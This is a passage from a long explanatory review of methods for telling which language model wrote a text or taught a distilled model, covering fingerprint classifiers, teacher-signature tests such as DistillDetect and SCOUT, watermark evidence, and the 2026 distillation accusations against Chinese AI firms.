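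Modarres and colleagues measured how length affected accuracy on their most heavily altered answers, which they had both paraphrased and stripped. The classifier picked the right one of eight models about 22% of the time from the first 50 words, about 27% from the last 50 words, and about 50% from the full text. Related models were also hard to tell apart. For pairs of Llama models, accuracy on unaltered answers ranged from 61% to 72%, compared with 50% by chance.

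The task matters even more. This table shows their results for one set of prompts, after training on three others.

| What the eight models had to do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Argue or give advice | 95.3% |
| Write creatively | 87.8% |
| Explain something | 84.7% |
| Combine supplied sources | 39.4% |
| Rewrite a text | 35.9% |

It is harder to tell which model wrote a text when the prompt supplies most of the words, because the model has few choices left to make. Watermarks are harder to detect in such text for the same reason.

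A tester who has access to a model can make up for weak evidence by collecting more answers. Suppose a classifier is right 60% of the time on answers from two closely related models. If its errors are independent, a majority vote over 101 answers from one of them is right about 98% of the time. But more answers do not help against a systematic error, such as misidentifying a new version because its style has moved closer to a rival's.

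An ordinary classifier has to name one of its candidates, even if the model that wrote the text is not among them. When Sun and colleagues left a model out of training, the classifier assigned that model's texts to the others. High accuracy among known candidates is therefore a poor guide to how often the classifier would name the wrong model in an investigation where the writer could be any model.

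### Are models growing more alike?

If all models came to write the same way, fingerprints would disappear. In 2025, Jiang and colleagues argued that models already form an "Artificial Hivemind", giving similar answers even to open-ended questions. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared models from three years and found that the diversity of their answers had fallen significantly. Both studies represented the meaning of each answer as a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and counted two answers as similar if their embeddings pointed in nearly the same direction.

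*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) showed that this measure makes answers look more alike than they are. Jiang and colleagues had treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. But when answers to the same prompt expressed different ideas, 20–32% of pairs still exceeded 0.8 because they shared a subject and a format. Pairs in the original data exceeded the threshold two to three times as often, so some convergence remained. In the team's own test, 80.5% of 750 metaphors about time compared it to a river.

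A shared idea does not prevent attribution if each model words it differently. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, therefore measured content and form separately. For each of 25 features, they compared the average distance between answers by different models, *D*(inter), with the distance between answers by the same model, *D*(intra), and between randomly paired answers, *D*(random). Their similarity score is

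*N* = (*D*(random) − *D*(inter)) / (*D*(random) − *D*(intra)).

A score of 1 means two models' answers differ no more than two answers from the same model do. A score of 0 means they differ as much as random pairs. The table gives the score for 18 models and, for five open families, the change in the distance between models from 2024 to 2026.

| Feature | *N* | Change in distance between models |
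|---|---|---|
| Overall meaning (embeddings) | 0.905 | −10.0% |
| Meaning, compared sentence by sentence | 0.805 | +9.6% |
| Use of lists | 0.700 | −39.8% |
| Shared word sequences | 0.341 | +1.2% |
| Variety of vocabulary | 0.332 | +78.0% |
| Opening phrases | 0.115 | +85.1% |
| Closing phrases | 0.101 | +169.0% |

The models converged in overall meaning and in their use of lists, but moved apart in vocabulary and in how they start and finish their answers. Each model also became more repetitive. The distance between answers by the same model changed significantly for 22 features, and shrank for 17 of them. The divergence between models and the repetition within each one should both help a classifier, which needs differences between models to be large compared with the variation within each. However, Qiu and colleagues did not train a classifier, and most of their models were small and open.

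*Beyond Via* (Geng, Dong and Poibeau, 2026) compared classifiers on older and newer models and found the newer ones harder to tell apart. The researchers had models from four families polish 2,000 abstracts of scientific papers, then applied the method of Sun and colleagues. In one typical setting, where chance was 25%, accuracy was 78.6% for older models, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, and 63.0% for newer ones, such as GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5. Geng and colleagues suggest that the models may be becoming more alike.

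The change in accuracy varied between pairs of models. Accuracy fell from 93.4% to 70.9% for DeepSeek and Claude, but rose from 76.9% to 83.8% for DeepSeek and Gemini. Each change was in the same direction with all three classifiers and both prompts the team tried. The newer models also kept more of the original abstracts' wording, so the abstracts contained less of the models' own writing, which may explain part of the drop.

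## Teachers' unmarked writing habits in their students

If students learn watermarks by copying token frequencies, they should pick up their teachers' ordinary writing habits in the same way.

### Changing the text and changing the base model

Sun and colleagues tested this in two experiments. In the first, they fine-tuned two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on UltraChat, a collection of dialogues that ChatGPT wrote. A classifier could tell the two models apart with 96.5% accuracy before this training and 59.8% after it. Random guessing would give 50%.

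Researchers fine-tuned two copies of the base model Qwen2.5-7B on answers to the same prompts. One copy learned from answers written by the chat version of Llama, and the other from answers written by the chat version of Gemma. A classifier told the two students apart with 98.9% accuracy.

| Base models | Training text | Accuracy in telling the students apart |
|---|---|---|
| Different | Same | 59.8% |
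| Same | Different | 98.9% |

Together, the two experiments suggest that a student's style comes mainly from its training text. The Qwen experiment alone cannot show how much the base model matters, because both students started from the same one. The experiment with Llama and Gemma shows that the base model matters little once two models have trained on the same text, though it still has some effect, since 59.8% is above chance. Fine-tuning on chat data in general does not explain why Llama and Gemma ended up so similar, because it would have made the two copies of Qwen write alike as well.

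However, these classifiers learned from the students' own texts, so their accuracy shows that the two Qwen students differ but not that each one writes like its teacher. An investigator usually has to match one suspect model to one of several possible teachers. Resemblance also doesn't show which model learned from the other. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier without GPT-4o's texts and then tested it on those texts. It attributed 55.9% of them to Phi-4, a later Microsoft model that learned from a large amount of synthetic text.

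### Matching sentence patterns

Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, tried to identify the teacher from a student's text alone. Their students were copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and the five candidate teachers were two Llama 3 models, Mistral-7B, Mixtral and Gemma 2 9B. Each student learned from one teacher to do one task, such as summarising news or answering science questions.

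The obvious methods of identifying a student's teacher from the student's text failed. Gemma gave much lower probability to summaries by its own student than to other models' summaries, the opposite of what one might expect from a teacher. Comparing the words or meanings of students' and teachers' texts did little better than guessing.

Parts of speech worked better. "A quiet story about" and "the old house near" share no words, but both follow the pattern determiner, adjective, noun, preposition. Wadhwa and colleagues collected the 50 most common patterns of four parts of speech in the teachers' texts and recorded which ones occurred in each text. They trained a simple classifier to recognise the teachers from these patterns, then applied it to the students' texts.

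The pattern-based classifier identified the right teacher for 51–71% of texts, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing. A classifier that used sequences of one to four words was right for 44–68%. The pattern-based classifier did better on six of the seven tasks, and the two were nearly equal on general instructions. The paper's text gives figures up to eight percentage points lower for some tasks, but with the same ranking.

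Students therefore inherit their teachers' sentence structure as well as the words they use often. But Wadhwa and colleagues say the practical value of these accuracies is unclear, and their classifier must always choose one of the five candidates.

### Measuring what training changed

Much of a student's style comes from sources other than the suspected teacher. A tester who has an earlier version of the student can subtract most of that. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, use this idea in a method called DistillDetect. The tester needs open access to the student and to a *reference*, ideally the same model just before distillation. The software

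1. collects every candidate teacher's answers to a set of prompts,
2. measures the average loss per token on each answer, under both the reference and the student,
3. subtracts the student's loss from the reference's, and
4. picks the candidate whose answers show the largest average drop.

Suppose a student's loss on teacher A's answers fell from 1.2 to 0.9 during training, while its loss on teacher B's fell from 0.7 to 0.6. The student still predicts B's answers better, perhaps because B writes simply. But its loss fell by 0.3 on A's answers and only 0.1 on B's, so A is more likely to be its teacher.

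Rawat and colleagues distilled small models from Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-120B, training each student on about 1,000 maths answers. They kept the 19 students that had improved and tested them with prompts from a different collection. DistillDetect identified the correct teacher from four candidates for all 19. Without the reference, the same losses identified the teacher for 29% of the Llama students and none of the Qwen or GPT-OSS students.

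The method also worked on models that other people had distilled. From ten candidates, it correctly picked DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher of all six of DeepSeek's official distilled models and of s1.1-32B, a student trained by an academic team.

However, the method's accuracy fell from 100% to zero when the tester had only R1's final answers, without its reasoning traces. This is a serious limit because many commercial models hide their traces. The reference model must also resemble the student. For students that started from an instruction-tuned Llama model and learned from GPT-OSS, the method failed completely when the reference was a base model without that tuning.

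Prompting a teacher to answer in an unusual format can also make it harder to identify. Rawat and colleagues trained four students on answers that Llama-3.3-70B gave in such a format. DistillDetect identified the teacher of only two students when it used Llama's ordinary answers, and of three when the tester gave each candidate teacher a few of the student's answers as examples to follow.

Deciding whether any candidate was the teacher is harder than picking the most likely one. DistillDetect measures the gap between the two highest-scoring candidates and accepts the first only if the gap is significantly above a threshold on two sets of prompts. With thresholds based on students of the same teachers, it detected 13 of the 19 students, including all 12 students of the two reasoning models but only one of Llama's seven. It never named a candidate when the true teacher was missing. With thresholds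 based on students of other teachers, it wrongly named a candidate in five of 19 cases. The size of the gap depends mostly on the teacher, so a threshold that suits one teacher may not suit another.

Rawat and colleagues also found that OpenAI's o1 and o3 use unusually many characters outside the basic English set. Their test compares a model's loss on o1's original answers with its loss on copies that replace these characters with codes. Training on o1's answers should make the originals more predictable relative to the copies. The difference in loss was 0.057–0.073 for four students of o1 and at most 0.037 for models that probably had not learned from it. Some differences in the second group were also statistically significant, and the team treats the test as a clue rather than proof.

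They then examined released models whose teachers are unknown. For Alibaba's QwQ-32B, with its preview version as the reference, DeepSeek-R1 was the highest-scoring candidate teacher by a wide margin. R1 was released between the two versions, which is consistent with this result. For R1, o1 and the QwQ preview scored near the top, and R1 also showed the unusual-character signal. GPT-OSS had no suitable reference, so the team used GPT-2 XL, which it considers unreliable. The team describes all these results as preliminary, partly because the candidates may have learned from one another. One member of the team works at OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models.

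### Checking a named teacher

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, describe Zeng and colleagues' Distillation Lineage Inspector (DLI, 2026) as a method for investigators who already suspect a particular teacher. It checks whether the suspect model is connected to that teacher. If the tester can read only text, DLI requires *shadow distillation*, in which the tester distils practice models to learn what inheritance looks like, and then trains an auditor. This takes more work than comparing existing texts. Jang and colleagues did not include DLI in their experiments, so they give no accuracy figure to compare with those of the other methods.

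A tester who knows the teacher can also ask which of the student's sentences came from it. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, had three distilled reasoning models answer difficult maths and science questions. For each sentence, they computed the geometric mean of its token probabilities under the distilled model, its teacher and the student before distillation, then sorted the sentences into four types.

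| Type of sentence | Pattern of probabilities |
|---|---|
| Shared | All three models give similar probabilities |
| Teacher | The teacher's is clearly higher than the original student's |
| Student | The original student's is clearly higher than the teacher's |
| Boosted | The teacher and original student agree, but the distilled model differs |

For example, a sentence is a teacher sentence if its probability is 0.8 under the distilled model, 0.7 under the teacher and 0.3 under the original student. If its probability were instead 0.5 under both the teacher and the original student, it would be a boosted sentence, meaning that distillation made it more likely even though it was no more typical of the teacher than of the original student.

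Teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of the output on average. The teacher sentences clustered near the start, where the models analysed the question and planned their work. This shows that students keep their teachers' habits on questions they did not train on. The study does not test attribution, because Liu and colleagues knew the teachers and reported no rate of correct identification. For LIMO-v2, which had several teachers, they tried more than one.

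Correct answers tended to contain more teacher sentences than wrong ones. To test whether these sentences help, the team trained new students on the teacher's answers that contained the most of them. These students' average accuracy on four maths tests was 1.7 to 2.5 points higher than that of students trained on randomly chosen answers. But much of the benefit may come from length. In the one setting where the team also tried choosing the longest answers, accuracy was 57.9%, compared with 58.7% for their method and 56.2% for random choice.

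### SCOUT

Released models have often gone through further training after distillation, and outsiders may have neither an earlier version of the model nor access to its token probabilities. Jang and colleagues designed SCOUT for this situation, and it needs only text from the suspect model and the candidate teachers.

The tester gives all of them the same 200 prompts and keeps the first 2,000 characters of each answer. The software then

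1. labels each word and punctuation mark with its part of speech,
2. counts every sequence of three, four or five labels,
3. averages each candidate's counts over all prompts to get its *profile*, and
4. discards the 15% of sequences whose frequencies vary least between candidates, relative to their average frequency.

A profile collects writing habits that appear only occasionally in individual answers. Llama-3.3-70B divides its solutions into numbered steps, Qwen3-8B often writes "let me", and GPT-OSS-120B drops small words, as in "Need third". The profile leaves out sequences that all the candidate teachers use about equally often, because they do little to identify the teacher.

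Next, the software measures how far each of the suspect's answers is from each profile. The distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists of counts. It is 0 if the lists contain the same sequences in the same proportions and 1 if they have none in common.

These distances are not directly comparable, because a candidate with a very ordinary style is close to everyone. SCOUT therefore uses the other candidates as a yardstick. For each prompt, it calculates how far their answers are, on average, from candidate *T*'s profile. The calibrated score is

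*Z*(*T*) = average over prompts of [*d*(*T*) − μ(*T*)] / σ(*T*),

where *d* is the suspect's distance from the profile, μ is the other candidates' average distance on the same prompt, and σ is the standard deviation of their distances over all prompts. A lower score means that the suspect is closer to *T* than the other candidates would suggest.

Suppose the suspect's average distance is 0.40 from candidate A and 0.50 from candidate B. The other candidates' distances average 0.45 from A, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and 0.70 from B, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The scores are −1 for A and −2 for B. The suspect is closer to A, but most models are close to A. Its closeness to B is more unusual, so SCOUT picks B.

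SCOUT can also leave the teacher unidentified. It names the candidate with the lowest score only if the gap between the two lowest scores reaches a threshold, set using students whose teachers are known. In the example, the gap is 1. When Jang and colleagues tested this rule, they also required the gap to be significantly above the threshold on two sets of prompts, with the same candidate scoring lowest on both.

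The researchers tested two simpler explanations for the resemblance, sampling settings and answer length. The teachers had used different sampling settings, so the researchers generated new training answers with identical settings and trained the students again. All 19 students still moved closest to their true teacher. Answer length could not explain the results either, since methods that used only length failed for at least one teacher.

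### Twelve descendants of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek distilled R1 into two small Qwen maths models, and other groups have since trained these *parents* further and released the results. Jang and colleagues tested both parents and 12 of their descendants. Ten of the descendants had been trained further with reinforcement learning or similar methods, without any more text from R1, and the other two had been trained on additional R1 answers. Each test had ten candidate teachers.

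The team compared SCOUT with DistillDetect, the part-of-speech classifier of Wadhwa and colleagues, and two general-purpose language models that had to pick the candidate with the most similar style. The table shows how many of the 12 descendants each method attributed to R1. OpenMathInstruct and s1 contain maths problems, while OASST1 and Dolly contain ordinary conversation prompts.

| Method | OpenMathInstruct | s1 | OASST1 | Dolly |
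|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOUT | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| DistillDetect, reference from before distillation | 12 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| DistillDetect, parent as reference | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Part-of-speech classifier | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 as judge | 12 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Solar Pro 4 as judge | 12 | 12 | 1 | 1 |

SCOUT also attributed both parents to R1 on all four sets and never attributed either of the two original Qwen models to R1. With only five random prompts, it correctly attributed an average of 10.7 descendants on OpenMathInstruct and 11.7 on Dolly.

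DistillDetect's fall from 12 to 3 on the maths prompts shows how much it depends on the choice of reference model. The parents had already learned from R1, so comparing a descendant with its parent reveals only what later training changed. An outsider who does not know a model's history could easily choose such a parent as the reference.

SCOUT's perfect score is less conclusive than it looks because the 12 descendants are not independent cases. They all had the same teacher and came from only two parents. The method also had to choose a candidate each time, and the only models in the test that had not learned from R1 were the two original Qwen models.

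The result on conversation prompts also depends heavily on the share of sequences that the filter discards. SCOUT attributed all 12 descendants to R1 on both conversation sets when it discarded 10% or 15%. On OASST1, it attributed five to R1 when it discarded 5%, and one when it discarded 25% or none. On maths prompts, the filter made no difference to the count.

A larger problem arises when the candidates include close relatives of the teacher. In a separate test of seven models distilled from R1, SCOUT identified R1 as the teacher of all seven when the list had the original ten candidates, but of only one when the list also included the other six distilled models. DistillDetect, with the right reference, still identified R1 for six. Text alone may therefore reveal the teacher's model family but not which member was the teacher.

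### When the true teacher is missing

In a real investigation, the true teacher may not be on the list of candidates. Jang and colleagues tested this case with newly distilled students of GPT-OSS-120B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-8B, 19 trained on maths and 19 on conversation. They tested each student twice, once with all three teachers and an unrelated Gemma model as candidates, and once with its true teacher removed from the candidates.

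In the table, a detection means a method identified the right teacher on both prompt sets. A false accusation means it identified another model as the teacher after the team had removed the true one. Where there are two numbers, the first uses thresholds based on students with other base models, and the second uses thresholds based on students of other teachers.

| Method | Maths: detected | Maths: falsely accused | Conversation: detected | Conversation: falsely accused |
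|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOUT | 18 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| DistillDetect | 11 | 3, 10 | 13 | 5, 12 |
| Part-of-speech classifier | 14 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| Mistral as judge | 15 | 6 | 12 | 3 |
| Solar as judge | 15 | 4 | 15 | 5 |

SCOUT had the best combination of detections and false accusations in both groups. However, zero false accusations among 19 students is compatible with a true rate of about 15%. When SCOUT's filter discarded 25% of the sequences instead of 15%, SCOUT falsely accused a candidate for 13 or all 19 of the maths students, depending on the threshold.

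SCOUT also has more difficulty deciding whether to accept or decline when the teachers are unfamiliar. On maths, it chose correctly in 74 of 76 individual tests when its threshold came from students of the same teachers, but in 58 when the threshold came from students of other teachers. Jang and colleagues did not test the option to decline on the released descendants, so that option's error rate after further training is unknown.

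### When the signature appears and when it fades

A student picks up its teacher's signature very early in training. Rawat and colleagues tested a small Qwen student after every 16 training examples. The first 16 left the student unchanged because the learning rate started near zero. After 32, DistillDetect already ranked the true teacher first, whichever of the three teachers it was.

Jang and colleagues examined 13 series of publicly released checkpoints, with five teachers, to follow the signature through later training. This training included *preference optimisation*, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, and reinforcement learning. At each checkpoint, the team measured how much closer the model was to its teacher than to the other candidates, and compared this with the same measurement for the model before distillation.

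In every series, the student was closer to its teacher immediately after distillation and remained closer at all 21 later checkpoints, on both sets of maths prompts. The same was true of the 12 descendants of R1, but their signature did not consistently grow. Seven were closer to R1 than their parents were on OpenMathInstruct, but only three were on s1. Being closer also shows only that some of the teacher's influence remains, which may not be enough for a test to identify the teacher.

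Reinforcement learning may preserve the teacher's signature because the student trains on its own answers, which already contain the teacher's habits. When rewards depend on correct results, they put little pressure on the student's style to change.

The signature also appears in *diffusion* language models, which start with masked text and fill it in over several steps instead of writing from left to right. One such model, Dream-7B, had training data that included answers from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It moved closer to both, and all four of its tested descendants remained closer to both than the original model had been.

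Supervised training on another teacher's text does much more damage to the habits a student inherited from its original teacher, as it did to watermarks in distilled reasoning models. Jang and colleagues gave students a second round of training on 800 answers from a different teacher. SCOUT attributed the student to the new teacher in 16 of 36 cases after 40 answers, and in all 36 after 200. Its attribution never changed when the second round used more answers from the original teacher.

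The team then checked whether the first teacher's signature remained under the second's. In another 18 cases, it gave students 1,000 answers from a new teacher and removed that teacher from the list of candidates. After the first 20 answers, SCOUT still identified the original teacher every time. After all 1,000, it did so in only six cases, the number expected from guessing among the three remaining candidates. DistillDetect also switched to the new teacher in 14 of the 18 cases, even with a reference from before the first distillation.

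The effect of switching teachers on the student's accuracy depends on the second teacher. Median accuracy rose by 14.3 percentage points on both GSM8K and MATH-500 when the second teacher's students were better at maths than the first's, and fell by 10.5 and 13.6 points respectively when they were worse. A developer with access to a second strong teacher can therefore hide the first one while improving the student.

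## What a detected signature proves about a released model

A test for an inherited signature provides evidence about a model, but the accusation that follows is usually that a company's staff collected a rival's answers and trained on them without permission. A low p-value supports only part of that claim. The rest depends on how the teacher's text, or text in a similar style, reached the student.

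### Positive and negative results

| Evidence | What a positive result supports | What a negative result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark test with the key | The model learned, directly or through others, from text marked with that key | Training on unmarked text, on too little marked text or on an untested subject |
| Membership inference | The model trained on these particular passages | Training on the teacher's other answers |
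| Attribution by fingerprint | The model writes more like this candidate than like the others on the list | A teacher missing from the list, or one whose habits later training has covered up |
| Comparison of the models' internals | The model probably started from a copy of the other one | Training on another model's text |
| The provider's account records | Someone collected the teacher's answers | Collection through resellers, the web or accounts the provider missed |

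The watermark test is the clearest to interpret because its null hypothesis is exact and its false-alarm rate follows from the random key. Rejecting the null hypothesis establishes that the model was trained on marked text, but not when this happened, who the text came through, or whether the developer knew.

A tiny p-value can also come from training on only a little of the teacher's watermarked text. In the 2024 radioactivity experiments, a supervised test with open access gave a p-value below 10⁻³⁰ when only 1% of the student's fine-tuning text was watermarked. The p-value measures the strength of the evidence against the hypothesis that the student trained on no watermarked text, not how much of that text it trained on.

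The calculation also fails if the accuser chose the key after seeing the suspect's text. Someone who tries 1,000 keys on an unexposed model should expect the best of them to give a p-value of about 0.001. Outsiders therefore need evidence that the provider fixed the key beforehand. Text that the provider's model generated before the dispute could be that evidence, since it should carry the same key's watermark.

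A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one. Anthropic announced Claude's watermark only in August 2026, so even a perfect test for it would presumably find nothing in a student model that learned from Claude's earlier text. A tester may also have missed a signature by asking about the wrong subject, or the developer may have erased it by training the student further.

Attribution has no comparable null hypothesis because it only ranks the candidates. Even with a rule for declining to answer, such as SCOUT's, researchers have to estimate the error rate on sample student models, which may not resemble the suspect model.

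### How a teacher's text can arrive indirectly

Other than deliberate distillation, the simplest explanation for a detected signature is that the model was trained on marked text from the public web. People publish what chatbots write for them, and developers collect web pages in bulk for pretraining, so a developer could train on a lot of marked text without ever prompting the teacher model.

It is uncertain how strong a trace watermarked web pages would leave in a model trained on them. In the experiments with watermarked test questions, the questions could leave strong evidence when they made up 0.04% of the training data, but the model saw them several times and the testers had their exact wording. Scattered web pages would probably leave much less. To check whether a trace came from the web, an accuser could run the same test on models of a similar age from unconnected developers. If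 it did, those models should show it too.

Private transcripts don't settle the question either, because people buy and sell them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes proxy services that give users in China access to Claude, save the conversations and sell them. It reports that the Chinese company SenseTime bought such transcripts. If a model had memorised Claude's answers to a particular account, membership inference could show that the model trained on them. But the account's holder might be an ordinary user who didn't know that anyone kept a copy.

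A released model may also have acquired the signature through an intermediate model. Suppose a watermarked teacher writes green tokens 40% of the time, when chance would give 25%. A second company trains on its text and releases a model that writes them 30% of the time. A third company trains on that model's text, and its own model ends up slightly above 25%. A positive test of the last model correctly rejects the null hypothesis, even though its developer never used the teacher. A faint trace may point to such a chain, but a small amount of direct training also leaves one. A company can also pick up a trace by fine-tuning someone else's open model, whose weights may already contain one.

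With closed access, the tester may be examining the output of the teacher instead of the student. Anthropic says in the same report that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, silently forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's, with almost 300,000 requests forwarded in one ten-day period. A test of Kimi on those answers would have found a strong match with Claude because Claude wrote them. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek did the same for selected users of outside coding tools such as Claude Code, so the result could have depended on which program the tester used. Running downloaded weights on one's own hardware avoids this problem.

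### Resemblance has no direction

A fingerprint match has even more possible explanations, because two models can write alike when neither has seen the other's text. Sun and colleagues show how misleading a match can be, using six models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and Microsoft's Phi-4. They left out one model at a time, trained a classifier on the other five, and had it label the missing model's answers. The correct label was never available, so the experiment measured which of the other models the missing one most resembled.

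The classifier labelled 82.8% of Grok's answers as ChatGPT's, but it also labelled most of Claude's and Gemini's answers that way. xAI may have trained Grok on ChatGPT's text, or all three companies may have trained on some ChatGPT text, which was common on the web by then. Or ChatGPT may have had the most ordinary style of the five candidates. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

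When ChatGPT was the missing model, the classifier assigned 55.9% of ChatGPT's answers to Phi-4, which came out months later and so cannot have taught it. When DeepSeek was missing, the classifier assigned 76.0% of its answers to Phi-4. DeepSeek and Phi-4 both came out in December 2024, which left little time for either to learn from the other's released version. When Phi-4 was missing, most of its answers went to ChatGPT or DeepSeek. A resemblance between two models therefore doesn't show which of them, if either, learned from the other.

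Release dates can rule out some directions of copying but cannot confirm the remaining one, because both models may have learned from the same source. Sun and colleagues note that language models' training data overlap heavily and often include the same web crawls, Wikipedia and Stack Overflow. Models can also share generated training text. After Llama and Gemma had trained on the same ChatGPT dialogues, a classifier could barely tell them apart, and someone who compared only those two models might have concluded that one had copied the other.

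A keyed watermark test largely avoids this problem, since shared text can systematically raise the score only if some of it carries the mark.

### Shared weights and shared text

Two models may also be alike because one began as a copy of the other. A model's initial weights and its training text can come from different models. DeepSeek's small distilled maths models, for example, got their initial weights from Qwen and their training text from R1.

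A text classifier can confuse a model trained on another model's output with one built from that model's weights. For example, a fine-tuned Llama model may write like Llama even if its developer never collected any Llama answers. A tester with access to both models' weights can investigate whether one was built from the other by comparing how they process text internally.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) do this in *ATTNDIFF*. They write pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "parallel lines never intersect" and "parallel lines always intersect". For each prompt, they record the model's *attention*, the weight that each token gives to the tokens before it. The software then

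1. subtracts one prompt's attention pattern from the other's,
2. summarises the change in each part of the model with three numbers,
3. works out which prompt pairs produce similar changes, and
4. compares these similarities between the two models, with 1 as the highest score.

The last two steps let the tester compare models with different numbers of layers. With 60 pairs, related models typically scored above 0.98, and models from unrelated families scored below 0.22. Among descendants of Llama-2-7B, a finance model trained on 5 million more tokens scored 0.999, and Llemma, a maths model trained on 700 billion more, still scored 0.986.

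A high score is therefore good evidence of shared weights, but intermediate scores are harder to interpret. FuseLLM-7B, which combines three models through their output distributions instead of averaging their weights, scored 0.996 against Llama-2-7B and about 0.8 against each of the other two. Zhang and colleagues count scores around 0.8 as a success because they want their test to recognise stolen models after many kinds of alteration, including distillation. However, such scores make it harder to tell copied weights from copied text.

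### How many flagged models are innocent

Suppose a provider tests 1,000 released models, 20 of which trained on its marked text. The test detects 65% of such models at a false positive rate of 1%, as WM-Basin did with a three-token window. It flags 13 of the 20 and about 10 of the other 980. So even with a 1% false positive rate, about 43% of the flagged models did not train on the marked text.

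The share depends on how many of the 1,000 models really trained on the text:

| Models that trained on marked text | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flagged models that are innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 325 | 5 | 1.5% |
| 100 | 65 | 9 | 12% |
| 20 | 13 | 10 | 43% |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 88% |

Nobody knows which row describes the models now on the market, but other evidence can justify using a higher row for a particular suspect. If account records already make distillation as likely as not, the first row applies, and a positive result is convincing, though a negative result is less so. The test would miss 175 of the 500 models that trained on the text and correctly pass 495 of the other 500, so 26% of the models that passed would have trained on it.

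A stricter cut-off also makes positive results more reliable. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, WM-Basin detected 45% of students. Among about 1,000 models, 20 of them real students, it would flag nine students and about one innocent model. A token-counting test that requires a p-value below 10⁻⁵ would flag only 0.01 innocent models on average, so its positive results would be trustworthy even if it detected few students.

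Fingerprint tests can't yet offer this. SCOUT made no errors on 19 maths student models, but that result is compatible with a false positive rate of 15%, at which it would wrongly flag 147 of the 980 innocent models.

"Innocent" here means only that the model had no contact with the marked text. Flagging a developer who picked up the text from the web counts as a correct detection, so the share of flagged developers who did nothing wrong may be higher than the table suggests.

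### The distillation accusations of 2026

The main public accusations rest on usage records rather than detected signatures. Of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February 2026, it attributed more than 150,000 to DeepSeek, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 13 million to MiniMax. Request metadata led to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In some cases, other firms had seen the same activity. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

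None of this evidence came from the text of the accused models. The evidence against MiniMax could not have, because Anthropic discovered the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. Anthropic uses the term "behavioral fingerprinting" for patterns in customers' requests, not for patterns in a student model's text.

If the request records are accurate, they are good evidence of who asked for the answers. The prompts also suggest a purpose. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which is useful as training text. But the records can't show how far the answers shaped a particular released model. An inherited signature is evidence about the model itself, though it doesn't identify who collected the text.

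In its September report, Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies and gave figures for five of them. The figures cover different periods, so they are not directly comparable.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
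| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

This time Anthropic also made claims about released models. It said Claude's transcripts had helped train Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but it reported no test of those models' text.

Other accusers have also focused on access. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its restrictions to collect its models' outputs. On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Google published a tracker of such threats earlier in the year.

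On 8 September, three US agencies (the NSA, the FBI and CISA) named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in an advisory. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the advisory lists which American models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests. The agencies call distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build their models. That claim is much stronger than saying the companies collected text, and counts of exchanges can't establish it.

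The agencies also suggested that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web points out that ordinary customers wrongly flagged as distillers would then get worse answers and have no way to know.

The closest thing to a public test of a disputed model is Rawat and colleagues' preliminary search for signs of OpenAI's o1 in DeepSeek-R1.

### The replies

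None of the three companies Anthropic accused in February had responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, and none of the six companies in the September advisory responded to requests for comment. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy dismissed the advisory as an attack on China's AI development. China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

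Some critics defend distillation itself. In June, after Anthropic first accused Alibaba, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime. He said that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic wanted to hold back China's progress. Anthropic added SenseTime to its list of accused companies three months later.

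In a July dispute over Moonshot's Kimi K3, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said Moonshot had secretly distilled American models, and US officials named Anthropic's Fable 5 among them. In *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reports that several AI experts objected to the lack of evidence and pointed out that a model's output is not copyrighted. Moonshot employee Randy Xian wrote that Fable had become public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so distilling Fable would have required Moonshot to train a frontier model in 15 days.

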